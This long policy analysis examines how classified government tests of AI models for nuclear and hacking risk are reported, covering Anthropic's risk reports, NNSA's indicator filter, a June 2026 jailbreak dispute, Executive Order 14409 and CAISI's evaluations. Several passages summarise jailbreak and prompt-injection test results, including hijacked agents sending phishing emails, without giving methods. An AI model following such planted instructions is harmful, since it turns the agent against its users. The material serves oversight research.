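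Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, uses the policy's four categories. It rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty. It does not rate the risk from nuclear weapons. The report says it concentrates on a small number of especially important catastrophic risks.

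The policy allows Anthropic to redact material to comply with the law, including national security restrictions, and to protect public safety, trade secrets or personal privacy. Anthropic intends to keep these redactions to a minimum. An outside reviewer must see a fuller version of the report and comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable, but only if the report covers a highly capable model, meaning one that passes the demanding research threshold, and the redactions prevent readers from judging the company's conclusions.

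These rules would be of limited use for a classified nuclear finding, because Anthropic would still remove anything it could not legally share with the reviewer. Anthropic staff with what the company calls "regular clearance" can read the unredacted final report, but this internal status does not entitle them to government secrets.

A more basic problem is that the rules deal with redactions, while the nuclear results are absent altogether. The contents of the February report list an "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that something is missing and can ask about it. They have no such sign when a whole subject is left out. The outside reviewer has to consider whether the report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks", which do not include nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund similarly criticize the policy as a whole for still letting Anthropic set its own goals, judge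 its own progress and decide what to redact.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the report's three threat models as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and the production of chemical and biological weapons, and notes that the list is not exhaustive. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld. He found the report moderately reassuring overall, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers have very little basis for presuming this about nuclear weapons.

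### The 2026 system cards

The system cards changed along with the policy. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 1, lists chemical and biological tests but no nuclear section. Both names refer to the same model, but the Mythos version has looser safeguards. Two cards from earlier that summer also group their weapons findings under chemical and biological risks. The Claude Opus 5 card does this in its summary of findings. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic judged that the model offered only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

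| System card | Date | Nuclear tester | Nuclear result stated | Nuclear numbers | Numbers for other weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | NNSA | None | None | Biology: uplift of 2.53 and 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | NNSA | None | None | Biology: uplift of 1.97 times in a trial with experts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No nuclear section | None | None | Biology: median expert rating of 2 out of 4 |

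The rating in the last row uses a scale that Anthropic published in full. Experts in biological and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in the expert's knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert gave the model a 4, which requires rare and crucial insights that only a world-leading expert could provide.

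The scale defines serious help without giving an attacker useful information. A nuclear version could use nearly the same words, and a single overall rating would not show which steps of bomb design the testers had asked about.

The September card also shows that a company can expand a sparse section in a later card. Anthropic ran no specific chemical tests for the 2025 cards, but for this one it had three chemistry experts try the model. Anthropic reported that two of them rated it as equal to its predecessor and comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0.

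The Energy Department put its contracts with Anthropic under review the same year, which made their relationship less certain. In November 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card still described the partnership with NNSA as continuing. The company's 2026 policy doesn't mention NNSA, and its September card doesn't show whether the testing continues. The review may not explain the missing nuclear section, because the policy had already dropped nuclear weapons in February, and Anthropic doesn't link the section's absence to the review in that policy.

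### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI ran its own tests of nuclear knowledge on o1, a model from 2024. The o1 system card describes work with nine outside experts and a set of unclassified questions. This is an unclassified proxy, a test that stands in for a classified one but uses only non-secret material. Its main advantage is that OpenAI can publish the method and the scores.

A low score on the proxy is reassuring, because a model that fails basic questions about reactors and nuclear materials will probably also fail harder, classified ones. A high score is harder to interpret, because the unclassified questions mainly test knowledge of physics. The proxy has therefore become less useful as models have improved at physics.

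OpenAI later acknowledged the limits of this approach, explaining that nuclear weapons work cannot be fully studied outside a classified context. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, made nuclear and radiological risk a research category. OpenAI studies the risks in such a category without setting the formal thresholds that trigger safeguards for biological and chemical weapons or for hacking. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gives no such explanation, but the practical effect is much the same, since a company without a nuclear threshold never has to announce whether a model has crossed one.

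The safety frameworks that Google and Amazon published in February 2025 set combined thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as Anthropic's did at the time. Under a combined threshold, a company can declare that a model is below the line based on its biology tests alone, a weakness already seen in the Opus 4.5 card. Meta's framework from the same month covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear ones. xAI and Google DeepMind have since agreed to support classified government testing too, so how to report a secret result is now a question for them as well as Anthropic.

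### Comparing cards with one another

Readers who can't check a test can still check how well a company has documented it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian laboratory Simula, reviews the June 2026 card and compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are and how the companies reported their findings. The researchers did not test the models.

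Comparing one company's cards over time can reveal that a subject has disappeared, which someone reading only the newest card would easily miss. Comparing different companies' cards shows what a developer could have published but didn't, such as a reason for treating nuclear risk separately, which OpenAI gave. Neither comparison shows how good the tests were, because a clearly written card can still contain a wrong result, and a poorly documented test may have been excellent, which could well be true of NNSA's work.

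## How cleared testers pass findings to uncleared developers

Most of the people who could fix a model work for the company that developed it and hold no clearance. If NNSA's testers catch the model giving real help with a nuclear weapon, they can't show those people the conversation. They can send a score, written guidance, a list of warning signs, or labels on test prompts, all of which reveal less. They can also brief the few company employees who hold clearances. Only Anthropic and NNSA have publicly described such an exchange in any detail.

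### Scores and written guidance

A summary score reduces graded transcripts to a number that uncleared people may read. If the score is much worse than last time, the company can delay the model's release or restrict who uses it. But an engineer can learn almost nothing from the score about what to fix. Suppose the nuclear score rises from 40 to 55. The new model may be better at physics, its training data may have included a leaked document, a safeguard may have broken, or the testers may have become better at drawing answers out. Each cause needs a different response, and an engineer can't tell from the score which one applies.

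According to the system cards, NNSA also sends Anthropic guidance. Precise guidance would reveal which step of bomb-making the model helped with, so a classification reviewer has good reason to keep it general. But general guidance covers too much. A warning to be careful with questions about nuclear materials would apply to much of an undergraduate nuclear engineering course. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published any of the guidance, so outsiders can't tell how specific it is.

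Short statements also change as people repeat them. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) traces one example from a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official then told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different abilities, and a developer would guard against them differently. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

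Developers may receive some findings only as a decision, with no explanation. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. The reasons given to the companies, if any, are not public.

### A list of warning signs

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment before NNSA and Anthropic began working on a remedy. NNSA used the results to compile a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The list was controlled but not classified. Anthropic called this crucial, because its uncleared policy and safeguards staff could read the list and build a filter from it.

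A list like this can leave out the most sensitive material because it describes the person asking, not the correct answer. A hypothetical entry might describe a user who claims to be a student but wants only the steps that no course would teach. A reader learns what to watch for without learning how those steps work.

For the same reason, the list is much better for monitoring users than for repairing a model. Engineers can't learn from it what information Claude has, which answers alarmed the testers, or whether a later version has improved. NNSA would have had to leave out any indicator that revealed too much, and those may well be the most useful. Anthropic can't tell whether the list is complete or heavily trimmed. The list reflects the models that NNSA had tested by mid-2025, and a newer model could help a bomb maker in ways that none of those could.

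Heidy Khlaaf doubts that the exercise was worth doing. In Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), she dismissed Anthropic's promise as a magic trick and security theatre. She reasons, according to the AI Now Institute's summary, that the filter is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection to the tests relies on the same premise and has the same weakness, since a capable model may work out what its training data left out. Even if she is right about Claude, the filter can flag a person who is trying and failing to build a bomb, though catching that person wouldn't show that the model had been dangerous.

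Anthropic wants other developers to copy the arrangement and planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*). Companies that did so would also get any gaps in the list.

### Labels on test prompts

To check whether its staff had understood the list, Anthropic used more than 300 synthetic prompts it had created from NNSA's examples, some worrying and some harmless. NNSA confirmed or corrected the filter's labels, Anthropic revised the filter, and they repeated the cycle.

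Each label is a single yes or no, so 300 of them hold less than forty bytes of information, about as much as a short sentence, and are fairly easy to release. NNSA also avoided confirming any technical claims by judging only whether a prompt was harmful. Labels can still leak a little information. If NNSA marked a prompt about an obscure material as harmful when Anthropic expected the opposite, Anthropic's staff would learn that the material matters.

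Besides the 94.8% detection rate and the absence of false alarms, Anthropic reported that the filter labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Together, these figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. Anthropic did not publish the counts, but the following ones fit its percentages and the total that FedScoop reported:

| | Filter flagged it | Filter passed it |
|---|---|---|
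| Harmful prompts (about 231) | 219 | 12 |
| Harmless prompts (about 85) | 0 | 85 |

All the errors were harmful conversations that went undetected. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described them as harmless conversations marked harmful, but later corrected this.

The exchange validated agreement between the two sides. People without clearances used an unclassified list to sort several hundred prompts, and mostly sorted them as the weapons experts would have. Neither side had to reveal a secret.

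The published test is much weaker evidence about false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless conversations would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 85 harmless prompts without an error. Suppose that 100,000 people ask Claude about nuclear topics and ten of them want a bomb. The filter would catch nine or ten of those ten. At a false alarm rate of 3.5% it would also flag about 3,500 innocent people, and at 0.1% it would flag about 100. The test can't distinguish between these two filters. Anthropic found false alarms once it ran the filter on real traffic.

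The exchange also can't reveal a danger that NNSA was unable to hint at. Anthropic's staff extrapolated from the examples they were allowed to see, so if the testers' worst finding was too secret to appear in any example, it probably wasn't among the 300 prompts either. Repeating the cycle can also make the filter look better than it is, because a filter adjusted to NNSA's corrections will do better on the corrected prompts than on new ones. In its account, Anthropic doesn't specify whether the final figures came from new prompts.

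In a later, less artificial check, the filter flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic employees who were running routine tests and did not know about the filter. The test was blind in a useful sense, but the employees were presumably guessing at what a bomb maker would ask, much as the filter's builders had.

### What the company could not show the government

Anthropic also had to protect its users' data, so it could not give NNSA their conversations. An Anthropic spokesperson gave this as the reason for using synthetic prompts. The company found it harder to reconcile these restrictions with NNSA's than to do the technical work.

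NNSA can therefore recognize a dangerous nuclear conversation but doesn't see what Claude's users type, and Anthropic, which does, has only a list to judge it by. Neither can measure the filter's detection rate on real users. When the filter flags a real conversation, Anthropic's staff decide whether the flag was correct, and under this arrangement they can't routinely ask NNSA's experts. If the filter misses a dangerous conversation, it may well never be read by anyone qualified to recognize it.

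US law allows a company to disclose messages to the government in an emergency that threatens lives. That helps with a single suspected bomb maker but not with tuning a filter, which takes a steady supply of ordinary and borderline cases.

### Fixing a failure without seeing it

An engineer normally fixes a fault by reproducing it, finding the cause, making a change, and then retesting the original case and similar ones. An engineer who can't see the original case can't reproduce the fault, and can only guess at what to retest.

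A dispute in June 2026 gives some idea of how much this matters, although the finding came from Amazon researchers, not a classified test. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary on a Thursday to warn that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. The next day, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department arranged to meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff the following Monday, after the company had taken both models offline.

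Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic had to infer which report had probably prompted the order. The ban also covered its own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. One official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, while the company maintained that the government had explicitly approved the release.

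Over the next two weeks Anthropic went through the report with Amazon and the government, and was finally able to reproduce the finding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, some of them from competitors. Many found the same software flaws, and every model tested could write the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any ability unique to its newest models. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it could publish the comparison and name the models. If the finding had been a classified nuclear transcript, Anthropic could not have run the comparison, so it could not have learned whether the dangerous answer was new or had been available from its models for a year.

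Anthropic then trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The 99% figure applies only to that technique. Suppose there are fifty phrasings of a dangerous request and the testers reported five. A fix might block 99% of attempts that use those five but only 20% of attempts that use the other forty-five. A retest with the reported phrasings would show 99% of attempts blocked, but a user who picked one of the fifty at random would be blocked about 28% of the time.

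Engineers who can read the failure can at least write the other forty-five versions themselves. If the failure is secret, only cleared testers can write them. The testers also need new versions for every retest, because a company that repeatedly learns whether it passed the same questions will end up tuning its model to them. No public account describes NNSA retesting a Claude model to see whether a fix had removed the ability or only blocked the original phrasing.

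The new safeguard also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably innocent, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Choosing a margin is difficult even when engineers can see examples of both harmful and harmless requests, and it is harder when the failure is secret because they see mostly harmless ones. The company will hear quickly from nuclear engineering students who lose a useful tool because the filters block too much, but it may never hear about harmful requests that the filters miss.

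After the dispute, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. They proposed to score how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort an attack would need, and how easily other people could discover it. Because these scores describe consequences without revealing the method, a similar system might suit classified findings. A nuclear tester could perhaps report a large gain on a single narrow task without naming the task. The engineers would then know how urgently to look for the problem, though not where.

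### Employees with clearances

Companies could avoid some of these problems by getting clearances for their own staff. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* promises that cleared engineers will help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". That promise concerns the military's use of OpenAI's models, but the same researchers would also be well suited to receive classified test results.

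A cleared employee could in principle read the full transcript and understand exactly what went wrong, but she would have difficulty taking anything out of the room afterwards. She could work on a fix inside an approved facility, but any training examples she wrote to teach the model to refuse the dangerous questions might well be classified too. Someone would also have to decide whether a model trained on them could be released, since it might reveal which questions it had learned to refuse.

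A cleared tester could tell her uncleared colleagues that she recommends delaying the release, but she could not tell them why, or confirm or correct their guesses about the reason. The people deciding on the release would then have to weigh her unexplained advice against the known commercial cost of a delay. They might trust her the first time, but it would be harder the third time because they could not find out whether the earlier delays had been necessary.

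The government normally gives clearances only to US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. A company's leaders may lack access too. Federal rules for contractors that hold classified information require clearances for the senior manager and the security officer, but allow the company to formally exclude other directors from access. A board could therefore approve a model's release even though most of its members weren't allowed to know what a government test had found.

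How often this happens is unknown. No AI company has published an account of a board, a release committee or a cleared employee handling a classified test result. Anthropic has not disclosed how many of its staff hold a Q clearance, or whether anyone who has seen NNSA's full findings takes part in release decisions. In 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA, to its board and safety committee, so at least one director had long experience with classified information. Whether he has seen a classified result about an OpenAI model is not public.

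A company could give one cleared executive the power to stop a release without explanation. That would prevent colleagues from overruling a warning they can't read, but they also wouldn't be able to tell if the executive was wrong.

### How governments share other secrets

Intelligence agencies have long had to warn people who are not allowed to know the source of the warning. One standard tool is the tearline, a passage in a secret report that gives the substance without the sources and methods, so an official can pass on that passage alone. A report on foreign hackers might explain in its secret part how an agency got into their network, while its tearline lists the internet addresses the hackers attack from.

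The United States built much of its cyber threat sharing on this idea. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required agencies to set up procedures for sharing classified threat indicators with cleared company representatives and declassified ones more widely. Through its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme, the Department of Homeland Security also gave classified indicators to approved internet and security firms, which used them to block attacks on their customers without showing the customers the indicators.

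The department's inspector general found in 2020 that many of the shared indicators lacked the context companies needed to act on them, which is much the same complaint Anthropic made about the June letter. Even so, a company that receives a suspicious internet address can search its own records and find out within minutes whether the warning applies. It doesn't need to know how the government learned the address, which was the secret part.

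With nuclear weapons, the facts themselves are usually secret, so a tearline that removed the Restricted Data from a finding about bomb design would remove most of what an engineer needed. NNSA's indicator list avoids this problem by describing the people who ask about weapons instead of the weapons. The cyber approach probably can't be extended much further than that.

Hacking tests fit the model better because a developer can install a patch without learning how a classified test exposed the flaw. In its June 2026 order, the White House told agencies to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to find and confirm software flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. The government took a similar approach to encryption that December. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than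 expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA then issued a public warning and specific guidelines that let companies prepare without knowing the mathematics.

In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised the government early access to important models, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. The government made no comparable public promise about what it would send back, and the June order requires agencies to share their assessments only "as appropriate".

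The contact can also end for reasons unrelated to testing. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology and given them six months to phase it out, after the company refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions. That order prompted the Energy Department's review of its Anthropic contracts. If the partnership ended, Anthropic would presumably still have its filter and the indicator list, but no one with a clearance would correct its labels or tell it what its newer models could do.

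## What the US government publishes and what it withholds

The government publishes results from its tests of AI models, in addition to what companies report in their system cards. Until June 2026, the most detailed government results came from CAISI. CAISI's reports are unclassified and don't cover nuclear weapons, but they show how much the government was willing to publish about models' hacking ability and safeguards.

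### The DeepSeek reports

On September 30, 2025, CAISI released an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their tasks. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

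Some of the benchmarks were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies, which NIST did not name. So the government was already publishing scores from tests whose questions it withheld.

The report also had a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced it as proof that "American AI dominates". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate both American systems and leading Chinese models, but in NIST's description the instruction to publish applies only to the Chinese models.

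CAISI published its next DeepSeek report, on the V4 Pro model, on May 1, 2026. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields and found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The table shows where the two accounts differ.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
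| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | Secret | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly secret | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software benchmark and 16 points behind on the secret one. One would expect this difference if developers train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The difference doesn't prove that they do, because the two benchmarks test different skills, and DeepSeek's model also trailed by 14 points on the hacking benchmark, which is public.

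CAISI combined the scores with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. Here the pupils are models. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the probability that the model solves the task is:

1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task at its level. CAISI converted the models' abilities to a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. Readers can use these scores to compare the models without seeing the questions, but the results depend on CAISI's decision to weight all five fields equally.

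CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones that favoured DeepSeek. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science benchmark to rule out a faulty set-up.

CAISI labelled most of the gaps in its report. It estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks and marked the score as an estimate. It left two benchmarks out of its cost comparison and gave the reasons, including a technical problem with its own test run. V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of the other seven. In September, CAISI had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best, and the administration had advertised that result. CAISI published the new result even though it was awkward for the administration. It did not report on V4 Pro's safeguards or on any weapons risk.

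### One sentence from the weapons laboratories

NNSA publishes yearly reviews of the contractors that run its laboratories, because part of each contractor's fee depends on its grade. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on the Livermore laboratory covers October 2024 to September 2025, when, according to Anthropic, NNSA was testing Claude and helping to build the nuclear filter. The review's only sentence on the subject states that Livermore's experts helped shape a methodology that "transformed NNSA's understanding of AI-related risks" and helped identify ways for the wider government to adopt AI.

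The sentence doesn't mention a model, a developer, a score or a test. It appears under counterterrorism and counterproliferation, so the methodology could well be the one NNSA uses for red teaming, but it could also concern something else, such as the risks of the government's own use of AI. A reader unaware of the partnership with Anthropic would not learn from this that NNSA tests commercial models.

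Reviewers redacted several passages about warheads before releasing the document, but nothing around the sentence on AI, so NNSA apparently wrote no more about it. The same document reports that a fusion experiment produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, so a number isn't withheld just because it comes from a weapons laboratory. Livermore earned 95% of the $5.1 million fee available for its global nuclear security work that year, partly for the AI work, which is harder for the public to check than the fee.

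### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 moved the testing of AI models' hacking ability towards secrecy. Its third section requires three departments to build a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. It also requires them to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The Congressional Research Service calculated the deadline for both the process and the framework as August 1.

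The White House text divides the duties as follows. "Secretary of War" is a second title for the Defense Secretary, introduced by the administration in 2025.

| Duty | Who holds it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified benchmark, and share assessments "as appropriate" | The Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War, through the NSA director; the Homeland Security Secretary, through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the President's science and technology assistant; the Commerce Secretary, through the NIST director |
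| Make the "determination" about covered frontier models | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director; the science and technology assistant; the CISA director; others from the Department of War, as appropriate |
| Design the voluntary framework | The same three secretaries as for the benchmark | The same officials as for the benchmark |

CAISI does not appear in the order. Its parent agency, NIST, consults on the benchmark and the framework but has no role in the NSA director's decision. The section covers only hacking and also omits the Energy Department, so NNSA's nuclear tests continue under whatever rules they had before.

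The NSA director's power is less clear than most accounts suggest. The order refers to "such a determination" immediately after directing the departments to determine the threshold, so on the narrowest reading the director only sets the threshold. A later clause has developers ask "the Federal Government", without naming an official, whether a particular model is above it. Mingyan Liu reads the order as having the director both set the threshold and apply it. That is probably how the system works in practice, since the NSA has the expertise, but the order does not state it explicitly.

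Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", a group that the developer and the government choose together. News reports often describe this as access 30 days before release, but the public release could come weeks or months after the release to partners. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's terms. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

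The section bars the use of its own provisions to create a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models, but within two weeks the government used other powers against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model would presumably consider this.

The order's only phrase on disclosure is about sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", with no deadline and no definition of "appropriate". It doesn't mention the public, so it neither requires nor forbids publication. "Researchers" could include academics without a clearance, but the departments could comply by briefing a few cleared people at one company.

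The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing either. The order therefore didn't take away any right to see results. Until then, the public had seen results only when CAISI chose to publish them, and a week later it was uncertain whether CAISI would still do so.

### The instruction to CAISI

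On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo, relaying the story, described this as a pause while the administration put the new order into effect. The Journal cited anonymous sources, and the instruction is not public.

The reported reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Officials also disagreed over who should be in charge. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed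 nor denied the instruction, and described the President's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort". Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the move had intensified the debate in Washington over who should assess powerful AI.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to let CAISI continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He supported the NSA's role and accepted that powerful models create real security risks. He argued for publication mainly on competitive grounds, saying that open findings help American researchers and companies build better tests and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe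 Chinese models.

Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments, but the text gives that duty to the three departments together. The difference matters to anyone seeking a result, because the Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries have as much formal responsibility for sharing as the NSA does.

### What CAISI has published since

On July 17, three weeks after Budd's letter, CAISI published a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had finished the work on July 8, and the departments were still drafting the framework when the report came out. Either the June instruction never covered Chinese models, which the Action Plan had told CAISI to report on, or officials made an exception.

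The report was also revealing about American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes these hacking scores for comparison:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Five weeks after officials reportedly halted publication over fears about Mythos, a US government report gave Mythos Preview's hacking scores with its outer safeguards disabled. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models to see what they could do at full strength, but left the models' trained refusals in place. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, along with the patch for each, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult puzzles from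 a hacking competition platform.

The scores also show why a single secret threshold may be hard to set. Mythos Preview is well ahead of GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into attacks, while GPT-5.5 does slightly better on the puzzles. Which model is more dangerous for hacking depends on how the benchmark weights the two skills, and nobody outside the classified process can see those weights.

CAISI was just as open about safeguards, reporting that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. It also explained that anyone who runs a freely downloadable model like this on their own computers can bypass its safeguards.

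In July, CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot planned to make the model freely downloadable by July 27, so defenders had some warning. CAISI's publication list at NIST also includes an item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, published in August or later, and a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

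In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had "stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). NIST's list contradicts the literal claim that publishing stopped, but it has no report since June devoted to an American model. The models most likely to cross the NSA's threshold are American.

That gap predates the June instruction. The last full evaluations of American models on the list appear to be two from late 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. It tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, jointly with the British institute, and UK AISI still lists both evaluations. The instruction therefore stopped little of CAISI's recent public work. It mattered more for the reports that might have followed, because in May 2026 CAISI had gained access to models from three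 more American developers through new agreements. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on those agreements the same month, without explanation.

The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also moved closer to the White House. According to the Associated Press, officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). This could make it harder for them to publish a result that embarrassed the President or an American company he favoured.

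### The framework that nobody released

The three departments met their August deadline, according to a White House official. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on August 4 that the framework was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

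Ongoing talks could explain a delay of a few weeks, but they are a weaker explanation for the administration's refusal in the autumn to hand over key documents about the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an earlier agreement in a freedom of information lawsuit. The administration had released 132 pages of records in September, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described as "very partly" revealing the policy.

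Lawmakers complained early. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described them in August as attacking an "ad-hoc" strategy while the White House and the companies worked out secret safety measures. The complaint has some force because the framework is an agreement about procedure. The questions in a hacking test may need protection, and so may the threshold, but it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from knowing:

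- which companies have agreed to take part
- how many days of access they give in practice
- whether the government tests the final version of a model or an earlier one
- what happens if a model is above the threshold and the company wants to release it anyway
- whether a company may announce that the government has found its model to be a covered frontier model

The last of these determines what companies can say about hacking in future system cards. If the framework forbids companies to disclose the finding, readers can't infer anything from a card that omits it, but if disclosure is allowed, the omission is a reason to ask questions. Readers can't tell which applies while the framework is secret.

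Some parts could be legitimately sensitive. A company might not want rivals to learn its release schedule, and a full description of how testers receive an unreleased model would interest anyone hoping to steal it. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could gather sensitive model details in federal systems and make those systems a target. Officials could black out such passages and publish the rest.

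### What the British institute publishes

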